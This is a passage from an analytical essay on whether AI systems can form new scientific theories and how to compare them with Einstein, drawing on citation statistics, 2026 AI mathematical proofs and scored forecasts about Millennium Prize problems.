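The second premise is too strong. Mercury's unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds per century was only about one part in 12.5 million of the total angle the planet covers in that time. A program that minimised its average error over all planetary positions might well ignore it. But astronomers knew the drift to within about two arcseconds, so it was about twenty times the uncertainty. Zahavy writes that astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, but decades of searching had failed to find it. Einstein had noticed the problem by December 1907, when he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

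Physicists could also find a contradiction in their theories without new data. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no signal to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such inconsistencies, much as software finds bugs, but replies that finding a fault is easier than fixing it. He is right, but the difficulty is then choosing a good repair, and the lack of an error signal no longer explains why a model could not begin forming a new theory.

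### Does a theorist need a body?

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that bodily experience is not the only way to reach a new hypothesis, because a good diagram can also make a hidden structure visible. In his example, a model received a diagram from the theory of gravitational waves. The model suggested that the central mathematical structure was the same as one astronomers use to map unseen mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match.

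Farmer writes that one case can refute the claim that models can never make such a jump, but can't show how often they succeed. This case refutes the claim only if it counts as a jump, which is open to question because both structures already existed and the model only equated them. But Einstein's idea also consisted partly of equating two things, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that responds to gravity.

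Farmer also suggests that Zahavy's supporters could weaken their claim to say that scientific concepts originally came from people with bodies, and that a reasoner need only inherit those concepts. This version would not exclude language models, because they learn from text and diagrams that such people produced.

Balani and Panda use Max Planck as a second counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. He did not get the idea by imagining a physical sensation. Balani and Panda say he was responding to classical physics' prediction of infinite energy at high frequencies. Their history is doubtful, since Planck was responding mainly to new measurements that contradicted an earlier formula, and the infinity became a famous problem only later. The case still counts against the claim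 that forming a theory requires a body, but those measurements gave Planck an error signal, so it does not show how to form a theory without one.

Balani and Panda then propose their own limit, which is that a system can create a new axiom only if larger errors use up more of a physical resource such as energy. They argue that a model uses the same energy to produce a false word as a true one, so nothing forces it to give up a bad rule. They cite an experiment in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent on harder tasks while the uncertainty in its output hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model could not detect its own errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can create new axioms, and Balani and Panda have not tested their proposal. Also, unlike a bare model, an agent can keep working until a checker accepts its answer, in which case its mistakes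 do use extra energy.

A model would refute Zahavy's argument by proposing, without a person's guidance, a new physical principle that experiments later confirmed. The proofs of autumn 2026 do not refute it, because he restricts his proposal to the physical sciences and expected models to master deduction. But he says that mathematicians also need the jump, and that they make it in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". If so, a jump does not always require a body. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) goes further and argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference alone explains where new mathematics comes from.

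### From equations to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues warn that if a current trend in AI continues, AI may never propose a serious candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. In their account, physicists first predicted events from patterns, then found equations that fitted the data, and finally built theories on principles. The best-known AI systems have moved the other way, from early programs such as BACON and Eureqa, which searched data for equations, to systems such as AlphaFold, which only predict.

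They attribute the trend to human choices, saying that developers pursue prediction because it is immediately useful. The trend also depends on which systems one counts. *AI Feynman* (2020) recovered equations from a physics textbook, and *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a system that finds concepts and equations together. Both rediscovered known physics, so they show that work on explicit theories has continued, but not that it has produced new ones.

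Shalyt and colleagues also explain why AI has produced new solutions and equations in physics but no new framework. They write that a system can easily find new ideas if it can search through enough of them, but judging which ones deserve years of work is hard. The best physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong when judged by that consensus.

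One successful new framework from an AI system would refute the claim that AI cannot produce one. The closest attempt in physics that autumn was Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity, but he chose its physical assumptions himself, and specialists dispute whether it works. The trend looks less convincing than it did, though, because the most visible AI results of 2026 were proofs and formulas, which are fully explicit, even if few came from physics.

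An Asimov Press essay describes a similar danger, "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions. It argues that machine learning reduces errors on data whose categories people have already chosen, so a system cannot find an explanation that needs different categories. The essay's example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found that deaths increased as the land got lower. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places. The real cause was contaminated water, and the low districts were near the Thames. The essay argues that Farr could not have found this because he organised his data around air.

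Farr's records support the opposite conclusion. His 1852 table also listed each district's water supply. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal reanalysed it in 2004 using a statistical method not available to Farr, and found that water supply had its own effect on the death rate and arguably deserved the most attention. Better pattern-finding on the same data could therefore have pointed to the right cause. The essay's general point still holds for a system given a fixed table that lacks the crucial column, but it applies less well to an agent that can read about rival explanations and ask for other data.

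In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economist Noah Smith argues that human science looks for laws short enough to write down, but nature may also contain stable patterns too complex for a person to hold in mind, which AI could find and use. Shalyt and colleagues accept this possibility for fields such as protein folding. Such a pattern would be an important discovery but not a theory in Einstein's sense, because nobody could use it to explain anything to anyone else.

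### Rewards, search and earlier doubts

Reinforcement learning weakens the claim that models only produce likely text. In a common version, training raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its original probabilities. The ideal result is

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training resists change. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The right answer's weight becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, compared with about 1 for all the others together. Its probability rises from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent.

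AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of "Move 37", which it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Shalyt and colleagues count this as evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit. Wolf replies that the rules of Go already defined the problem, and that matching Einstein's work would be like inventing a game as good as Go.

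The formula supports his reply, because training can make a rare answer common only if the model sometimes produces it and there is a way to identify it as right. A Go program can check whether it won by counting the score at the end of a game. But in 1905, a reward based on the opinions of leading physicists would probably have favoured ether theories over special relativity.

Generating many theories and searching for a good one also works poorly if reviewers approve even a small share of the bad ones. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces a theory as good as special relativity, and reviewers wrongly approve 1 percent of the bad theories. After 10,000 attempts, they will have approved about 100 bad theories, and the good one, if there is one, will be hard to find among them. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean prevents nearly all such false approvals, but physics has no comparable tool.

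Even with a reliable checker, more attempts may not be enough. In the summer of 2026, Claude tried over 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without solving it, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. The attempt did produce a partial result, which the mathematician Youness Lamzouri later confirmed by a more intuitive method and extended.

Expert predictions about AI and hard proofs were mixed, although some people cite sceptics' mistakes about such proofs as a reason to dismiss their doubts about theories. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from late 2025, reports that some experts doubted what AI could do in the short term, which is different from claiming that hard proofs were impossible for it. In the same article, Terence Tao predicted that AI would soon settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. The proofs of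 2026 are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will hit a limit, but a weaker reason to expect new theories, because progress in mathematics depended heavily on automatic checking.

### "Do not" and "cannot"

Most of these writers make the weaker claim. Wolf's conclusion depends on current trends continuing, Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit, and the Asimov Press essay calls on developers to build a different kind of AI. Zahavy says "structurally incapable" in his summary, but in his conclusion he says only that "current" language models could not have invented general relativity.

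Nobody has proved that language models cannot form theories, which would require showing that their design rules it out. Balani and Panda's theorem establishes only that a model's weights, its input and one sampling setting determine the uncertainty of its output. It does not show which ideas the output can contain. Smith's opposite view, that AI will face only some of the limits that human scientists face, is also a bet, as he acknowledges.

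It is also unclear what "this kind of system" includes. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which an AI system can act, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, so that it could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happens. But an agent can already write and run a simple physics simulation. If an agent found a new principle this way, Zahavy could say that the simulation had supplied what the language model lacked. His claim about language models could then still be true, but nobody could use it to judge what agents can do.

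## Comparing an AI system with one exceptional person

In the arguments about new theories, Einstein is a standard that an AI system either meets or misses. Researchers who study eminence, or lasting distinction in a field, instead count the publications and citations of thousands of scientists and try to separate ability from quantity and luck. That separation matters for any comparison with Einstein because an AI system can produce far more ideas than any person.

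### How researchers measure eminence

Scientific output varies widely from person to person. Under Lotka's law, the number of people who make n contributions to a field is proportional to 1/n² (Simonton, 2014, *Can creative productivity be both positively and negatively correlated with psychopathology?*). For every 100 people with one contribution, about 25 have two and about one has ten.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also proposed the equal-odds rule, under which a person's number of successful ideas is proportional to the number of ideas they generate. If 2 percent of papers in a field become well known, someone who writes 50 papers can expect one success, while someone who writes 300 can expect six, along with 294 papers that few people remember. The most eminent scientists would therefore have the most failures. The rule is only approximate. *Not Quite Equal Odds* found that the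 link between the quantity and quality of people's ideas depends partly on openness to experience, a personality trait.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, counting the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after his university had forced him to retire.

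Luck alone could not explain the careers, because the most successful papers usually came from people whose other papers also did well. Sinatra and colleagues therefore wrote the impact of a paper as

impact = Q × p,

where p is the luck of the project and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. Both are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for about 82 percent of the variation between papers (0.93/1.14). Suppose all one knows about a physicist is that one of his papers had 100 times the typical impact. The best estimate is that he had 43 times the typical luck and 2.3 times the typical Q.

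A single great result is therefore weak evidence of exceptional ability, in a person or in an AI system. Several are much stronger evidence, and Einstein had at least five, four of them in 1905. That cluster does not fit the idea that successes come at random times in a career. In 2018 some of the same researchers reported that scientists' best papers often come close together, in "hot streaks".

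It is also unclear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect a scientist's education or institution. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence, based on repeated misprints, that authors copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a high citation count may partly reflect earlier fame. But the paper acknowledges that the simplest model of random copying doesn't fit the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied.

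Citations also take time. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) describes each paper's citation history with three numbers: its fitness, how soon citations arrive and how quickly they decline. In this model, only fitness affects the eventual total, so a ten-year count can rank a modest paper above a great one that took longer to be noticed. Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, now one of his most cited, attracted little attention for decades. Ten-year counts for the AI proofs of 2026 won't be available until 2036. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a further stage, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality and teach it to students. He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

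### Why Einstein is not a baseline

The claim that a system is better than 99 percent of physicists has a clear meaning if many physicists have attempted the same task, because one can rank their scores and see where the system falls. Einstein had one career, and nobody can set its problems again under the same conditions, so there is no spread of scores to show how far above him a system is or whether he would do as well a second time.

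If "as good as Einstein" means producing a theory like relativity, Einstein himself fell short of that standard for half his career. He spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and he did not find one.

Tao makes a related point about claims that AI can do mathematical research. He writes the claim as a template in which "some" AI tools, at "some" expense and with "some" level of human supervision, accomplish "some" tasks with "some" success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently can disagree about AI while accepting the same facts. The claim that AI will surpass Einstein leaves all these details unspecified, and it also needs to specify which of Einstein's abilities is meant.

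### The unit of comparison

About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours. This is an upper estimate, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to the problem partway through. If the full group worked only for the last 38 hours, after the result on the Euler equations, the total would be about 190 working years.

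The totals are very different in other units. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person thousands of years to read. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run. The last row of the table below assumes that a mathematician costs $200,000 a year.

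| Unit | Calculation | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 440 at most |
| Text | 100 billion words at 250 a minute | About 3,300 |
| Cost | $6.5 million at $200,000 a year | About 32 |

All three figures are large for one person, and two exceed any human career, so the effort is easier to compare with that of a research community. Nobody has counted the hours mathematicians spent on the problem after Leray's work of 1934. If 50 people had given it a fifth of their time for 90 years, they would have spent 900 working years.

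The 440 years do not show that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a mathematician's, or that a mathematician who lived that long would have succeeded. They are also a total for agents working in parallel, none of which worked for more than 88 hours. Einstein's steps towards general relativity between 1907 and 1915 each built on the one before, so a hundred Einsteins starting together in 1907 would probably not have finished in a month.

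Anthropic reports that Claude used 31 million tokens for its August result on the zeta function's zeros, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. Those tokens would cost about $1,550 at the price Willison used. A person could read them all in less than a working year, so comparing Claude with one mathematician is much more reasonable for this result.

### The best of ten thousand ideas

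An AI system can also beat a person by having more ideas, even if its average idea is no better. Suppose the quality of ideas is log-normal with a standard deviation of σ = 1 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.96 that Sinatra and colleagues found for luck. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. In terms of the median idea, the typical best is then

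e^2.51 ≈ 12 for 100 ideas, and e^3.85 ≈ 47 for 10,000 ideas.

With a hundred times as many ideas, the average idea is still 1.65 times the median, but the best one is about four times better. That is roughly the ratio between the Q of a physicist whom Sinatra and colleagues single out for consistently high impact (9.99) and that of a typical physicist in their study (about 2.5). With enough copies, a system with ordinary ideas could match the best work of a far more able scientist who has fewer ideas.

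For the very best ideas, volume helps much less. If a theory like relativity is worth 1,000 times the median idea, a source of ordinary ideas would need about 400 billion attempts to produce one, while a source whose ideas were all worth ten times as much would need about 500,000. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume the log-normal curve holds far beyond any data. But Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern in real careers. They estimate that doubling a physicist's number of papers adds about seven citations to the best one if Q is 1.2, and more than 50 if Q is 10.

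The calculation also assumes that the ideas are independent, but copies of one model tend to repeat each other. If 10,000 ideas include only 100 different ones, the best is worth 12 times the median instead of 47 times. *Quantity and/or Quality?* considers a similar limit for people, beyond which a researcher's additional papers only repeat ideas already in print.

Somebody also has to recognise the best idea, which is hard outside formal proofs. The paper on the first AI Scientist reported a correlation of 0.14 between two reviewers' scores. If both reviewers judge the same underlying quality and make independent errors, each reviewer's scores correlate with that quality at √0.14, or about 0.37. A reviewer who picked a favourite from 10,000 ideas would then typically choose one worth about four times the median (e^(0.37 × 3.85)), so most of the benefit of having 10,000 ideas would be lost.

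### Who deserves the credit

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a report on the Navier–Stokes proof, credits AI in the headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below. The article then describes the agents as autonomous but directed by the mathematicians. Each description is defensible because people and agents did different parts of the work.

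*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) recommends that papers disclose AI's part in formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. The table applies these four stages to three results and adds a row for steering, which often determines how people assign credit.

| Stage | Zeros on the line, August | Navier–Stokes, September | Riemann hypothesis, November |
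|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | A known quantity, though nobody had asked Claude to improve it | Clay Institute | Riemann |
| Steering | One employee, mostly by encouragement | OpenAI's staff, who chose where to concentrate | Alpöge, who chose the analogy |
| Solution | Claude | Agents | Alpöge and Claude |
| Verification | Claude, two mathematicians and Lean | Lean | Lean and several independent checkers |
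| Explanation | Claude, with a shorter note by mathematicians | A 166-page manuscript | Other mathematicians, with AI, still incomplete |

The August result is the one most plausibly credited to the machine. The employee, Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. After 650 failed ideas, he told it to try again, then mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped because Claude had been sceptical that it could make progress. Sumner contributed no mathematics, but he made the decision to continue, which Einstein had to make for himself.

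Researchers could measure each contribution by removing it. They could run the same agents without the staff's instructions, or give another expert the same model and six weeks. These tests are no longer possible for the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof is public and any new model may have learned from it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

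Einstein also had help, from Grossmann with the geometry and from his friend Michele Besso, whom he thanked in the 1905 paper for valuable suggestions. Historians still give Einstein most of the credit because he chose the question and decided which answers to keep. By the same standard, much of the credit for the Riemann proof belongs to Alpöge, even if Claude did most of the mathematics.

### Counting the failures

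Tao complains that in most public evidence about AI and mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of attempts, a reader cannot calculate a success rate or tell a reliable system from a lucky one. That number is known for Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures, of which the best model solved 2.9 percent in the first run.

OpenAI did report how many problems it started with for its October 2026 release. According to *From Solvers to Research*, it posed about 4,000 problems and selected results for a catalogue that now has 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The ratio of groups to problems is about 9 percent, but this is not a success rate because OpenAI chose what to include and one group can contain several results. The catalogue originally had 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because they depended on the same sign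 error.

A list of achievements can also mix different kinds of work. By 30 June 2026, a public list of AI work on Erdős problems had 538 entries, which *From Solvers to Research* sorts by type. In only 61 entries, or 11 percent, AI worked alone and no comparable earlier solution was known. Another 185 involved writing a result in a formal language such as Lean, and 84 involved searching the literature. Some entries describe partial or incorrect results.

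Researchers can keep better records. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on a branch of analysis, logs searches and failed attempts as well as results. It presents its 211 partial results as candidates for mathematicians to inspect.

Einstein is a selected success too. The world had roughly a thousand academic physicists around 1900, and people remember him because his theories worked. Comparing the best of thousands of AI runs with an average physicist favours the AI, and comparing one ordinary run with Einstein favours people. It would be fairer to compare the best with the best, chosen from similar numbers of runs and physicists, or the typical with the typical.

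### Strong in one field, weak in another

An AI system can exceed everyone in one field and fail in another, so an overall ranking depends on how much each field counts. Suppose a system scores 95 for proving theorems and 30 for forming physical theories, and a great physicist scores 70 and 95. These numbers are invented. If w is the weight given to theorems, the system ranks higher when

95w + 30(1 − w) > 70w + 95(1 − w),

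which is true when w is above 0.72. A mathematician and a physicist could accept all four scores and still disagree about who is better.

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared samples of mathematical texts by AI systems and people and found no single ranking that put either group above the other. The AI texts placed more emphasis on settling a question and on links between fields. These findings concern how results are presented, so they are only indirect evidence of how the systems found them.

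Einstein made no major contribution to biology or pure mathematics, so he too fell short of this standard of breadth. A 2025 chatbot could answer many more exam questions than he could, but few people would say that this made it a greater scientist.

### If Einstein had not existed

Another way to measure scientists is by how much later their discoveries would have come without them. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries are "multiples", which several people make independently. He thought many of the others only look unique because rivals stopped work when they heard the news. Merton still allowed for genius. He counted 32 multiples involving Lord Kelvin, and suggested that a genius is someone whose discoveries would otherwise take many other scientists to make.

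Special relativity came close to being a multiple. In 1900 Henri Poincaré considered two people who set their clocks by exchanging light signals, unaware that they are both moving through the ether at speed v. If they are a distance L apart, the signal takes L/(c − v) in one direction and L/(c + v) in the other. Because they assume the two times are equal, their clocks disagree by half the difference,

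½ [L/(c − v) − L/(c + v)] ≈ vL/c².

For clocks 1,000 kilometres apart on an Earth moving at 30 kilometres a second, this is a third of a microsecond. It equals the correction vx/c² in Lorentz's formula for t′, so Poincaré had found a physical meaning for that term five years before Einstein. In June 1905, weeks before Einstein submitted his paper, Poincaré also presented the equations in their modern form. But he kept the ether and still distinguished true time from apparent time.

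Einstein later wrote that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. Without him, physicists would probably have had all the equations but might have needed some years to give up the ether. He was ahead of his nearest competitors because he judged better what the equations meant.

General relativity is different. David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, heard Einstein lecture on gravity in Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and began working on the problem himself. He presented his own theory on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. In the 1990s, historians studied the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper and found that they lack the explicit equations, but part of a page is missing, so who reached the equations first is still disputed. Someone else could evidently have taken the last step at about the same time. But Hilbert started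 from Einstein's idea that gravity is the geometry of spacetime, and there is little sign that anyone else was close to that idea in 1907.

AI results are mixed by this measure. Anthropic's agents may not have sped up the discovery of the phage enzyme system at all, since the Copenhagen group says it found the system first. No one had settled the unit-distance conjecture in 80 years, though few people may have looked for a counterexample. The nearest competitors on Navier–Stokes also used AI, so their progress does not show how long people would have needed without it.

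### What a fair comparison would report

Several groups have proposed rules for reporting AI research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) checked 24 systems against its own proposed rules. It found that for 88 percent of the systems, the developers stated where people had intervened. For 67 percent, they reported the number of attempts and how they had selected results, and for 38 percent, they explained how they had checked that a result was new. *From Solvers to Research* also recommends reporting the exact target, the resources used and the scope of any verification.

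Comparing an AI system with a person requires the same information about both, as well as the range of tasks each attempted and an estimate of how close their competitors were. The table shows how much of this is available for two famous results.

| Item | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Einstein's general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Clay Institute; OpenAI's staff selected it | Einstein |
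| Resources | 130 billion tokens; "millions of dollars" | Eight years, with other work in between |
| Attempts | Six Millennium problems, one solved | A wrong theory in 1913; many rejected drafts |
| Human help | Staff moved agents and passed on ideas | Grossmann, Besso and others |
| Earlier work it used | Years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces |
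| Verification | Lean | Mercury's orbit; the eclipse of 1919 |
| Nearest competitor | Alpöge and Buckmaster, on a related problem | Hilbert, on the final equations |
| Range of tasks | Mathematics | Mainly theoretical physics |
| Later use by others | Too early to count | A century of physics and astronomy |

Some of Einstein's failures are on record. In a notebook from 1912 and 1913, he wrote down equations very close to the final ones of general relativity but rejected them, mainly because he wrongly thought they could not reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak. He returned to them almost three years later.

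## Predictions and how they turned out

By early December 2026, some of the dates company heads had given for their claims had passed, and others were only weeks away. A claim with a date is worth scoring only if some outcome would make it false. Musk's remark that Grok "might discover new physics next year" would be true even if Grok discovered nothing. The same standard applies to more cautious claims. Patel headed one part of his March interview with Terence Tao "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer", which gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

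| Claim | Due | What would fulfil it | Verdict, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: expects systems that match Nobel winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Work at that level in most sciences, done alone for days or weeks | Not yet due; close only in mathematics |
| Altman, June 2025: "novel insights" | 2026 | An idea from an AI system that specialists had not had | Hit, though Tao doubts how much anyone has learned |
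| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Altman gave no pass mark | Too vague |
| Musk, July 2025: Grok discovers useful new technologies | End of 2026 | A technology that started with Grok | Probably a miss |
| Musk, July 2025: "might discover new physics" | 2026 | Any outcome fits | Cannot fail |
| Schmidt, on PBS: "90 percent of the greatest physicists" in every pocket | "A few years" | Nobody has said how to measure this | Too vague |
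| State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026): an end-to-end discovery | October 2026 | An agent supplies the central idea and carries the work through to a paper | Partial, according to its editors |

### The companies' dates

Anthropic published its forecast in two forms. The weaker form says that such systems "could emerge as soon as" a given date, which cannot be proved wrong. The stronger form, on its website, says "we expect" and will be wrong if early 2027 passes without such systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes close to the level the forecast requires in mathematics. The reported discoveries in biology and physics have had only early tests or none. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to make similar advances in most other sciences within about four months.

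In June 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". If an insight is an idea that specialists had not had, this came true by August at the latest, when Claude improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function. Tao has a stricter standard. The New Indian Express quotes his reaction to the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared the method to strip-mining. But Altman's forecast counts as correct because it was about what a system could work out, not what people would learn from it.

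The best-known AI discoveries since Musk's forecast of new technologies have come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not Grok. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication two months before he spoke, so it doesn't support his forecast even if he meant AI in general.

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, though it might totally fail. By OpenAI's figures, its agents still needed help with about two out of three half-day tasks in October 2026. The intern goal had no pass mark, so it is defensible to say either that OpenAI met it or that it did not. Human interns also need supervision, but a laboratory might not accept one who needed this much help.

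### A discovery from start to finish

The forecast with the clearest criteria came from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital. In October 2025 its editors predicted that within a year open-ended agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, doing everything from the hypothesis to the paper. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* allows people to choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but not to supply the central idea. The best evidence would be independent reproduction, validation by specialists, or acceptance by a serious venue that knew about the agent's role. AlphaEvolve's results fall just short of this standard because people chose the problems.

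A year later the editors graded the forecast partly fulfilled. They cited reported discoveries from Edison Scientific (the company behind Kosmos), Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Co-Scientist, and noted that there was no broad agreement on how significant these were.

By the editors' criteria, rating Co-Scientist even a partial hit is generous, because scientists gave it the questions and tested the answers themselves. Anthropic's enzyme search comes closer to meeting the criteria, because an agent picked out the pattern itself, but people ran the experiments and the Copenhagen group says it made the finding first.

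The State of AI Report's editors have graded 69 forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partial counts as half. Only two of the ten forecasts from 2025 were hits. The record also depends on how the forecasts were worded. In 2024 the editors predicted that a major conference "or workshop" would accept an AI-written paper, so they counted Sakana AI's workshop paper as a hit. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) confirms that the editors grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict, so anyone can dispute it.

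One of their nine forecasts for 2027 is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. That would be a good test of expert work. Another forecast is just "AGI 2027", which nobody can score without a definition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and found that AI was speeding up this research less than it had predicted, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. The forecast of growth may therefore have been more accurate than the forecast of the level, so the grade depends on which one is used.

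### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

Forecasters without a product to sell also made predictions about mathematics with deadlines, many of them on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In November 2024, the combined forecast for *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) put the chance of this happening before July 2025 at 1 percent. No system solved one by then, as most forecasters had expected.

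Later forecasts gave dates that were much too late. In November 2025, the page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) showed a related forecast that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031, with a likely range from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came two years before that range began. On the same page, 21 forecasters gave a date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis.

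The forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis then moved quickly. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s, and he reproduces a forecast of 2035 from just before Alpöge's announcement. He warns that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the best-informed ones probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035. A separate Metaculus forecast, of June 2035, was for an AI system to solve a Millennium problem independently and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. Neither proof from 2026 clearly meets those conditions yet.

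The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Claude did worse when the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it for the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window, answering 0.05 percent and calling anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. In its review afterwards, Claude said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist.

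One way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The scores below are based on the assumption that both Lean-checked proofs count as solutions.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
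|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Claude, 2026 | A Riemann proof within 40 days | 0.05% | Yes | 0.999 |

Claude's mistake was much larger than the superforecasters', although the last two scores are almost the same. The superforecasters' forecast was 10 percent, and events with that probability should happen one time in ten, so a single case does not show that they were badly calibrated. Claude's forecast was 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. A logarithmic score, −ln p, penalizes that forecast much more heavily, giving Claude 7.6 and the superforecasters 2.3.

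The change in the forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of a general error than any single forecast. The expected date should move later as years pass without a proof, but within 12 months it moved more than 20 years earlier. If forecasters could have foreseen such revisions, they should have made them sooner.

Specialists were surprised too. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had yet made any progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see that in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude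 more shocking", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

Tao also discussed the Riemann hypothesis in October, but reports of his estimate conflict. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that he thought people and AI might manage a proof by 2050. The New Indian Express reports that he expected no proof before 2050, and Understanding AI, which links to a video of the remark, says a proof "might come in 2050". A proof in 2026 is compatible with the first version but contradicts the second. None of the three articles quotes his remark, so they are not a sound basis for judging his prediction.

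### General AI

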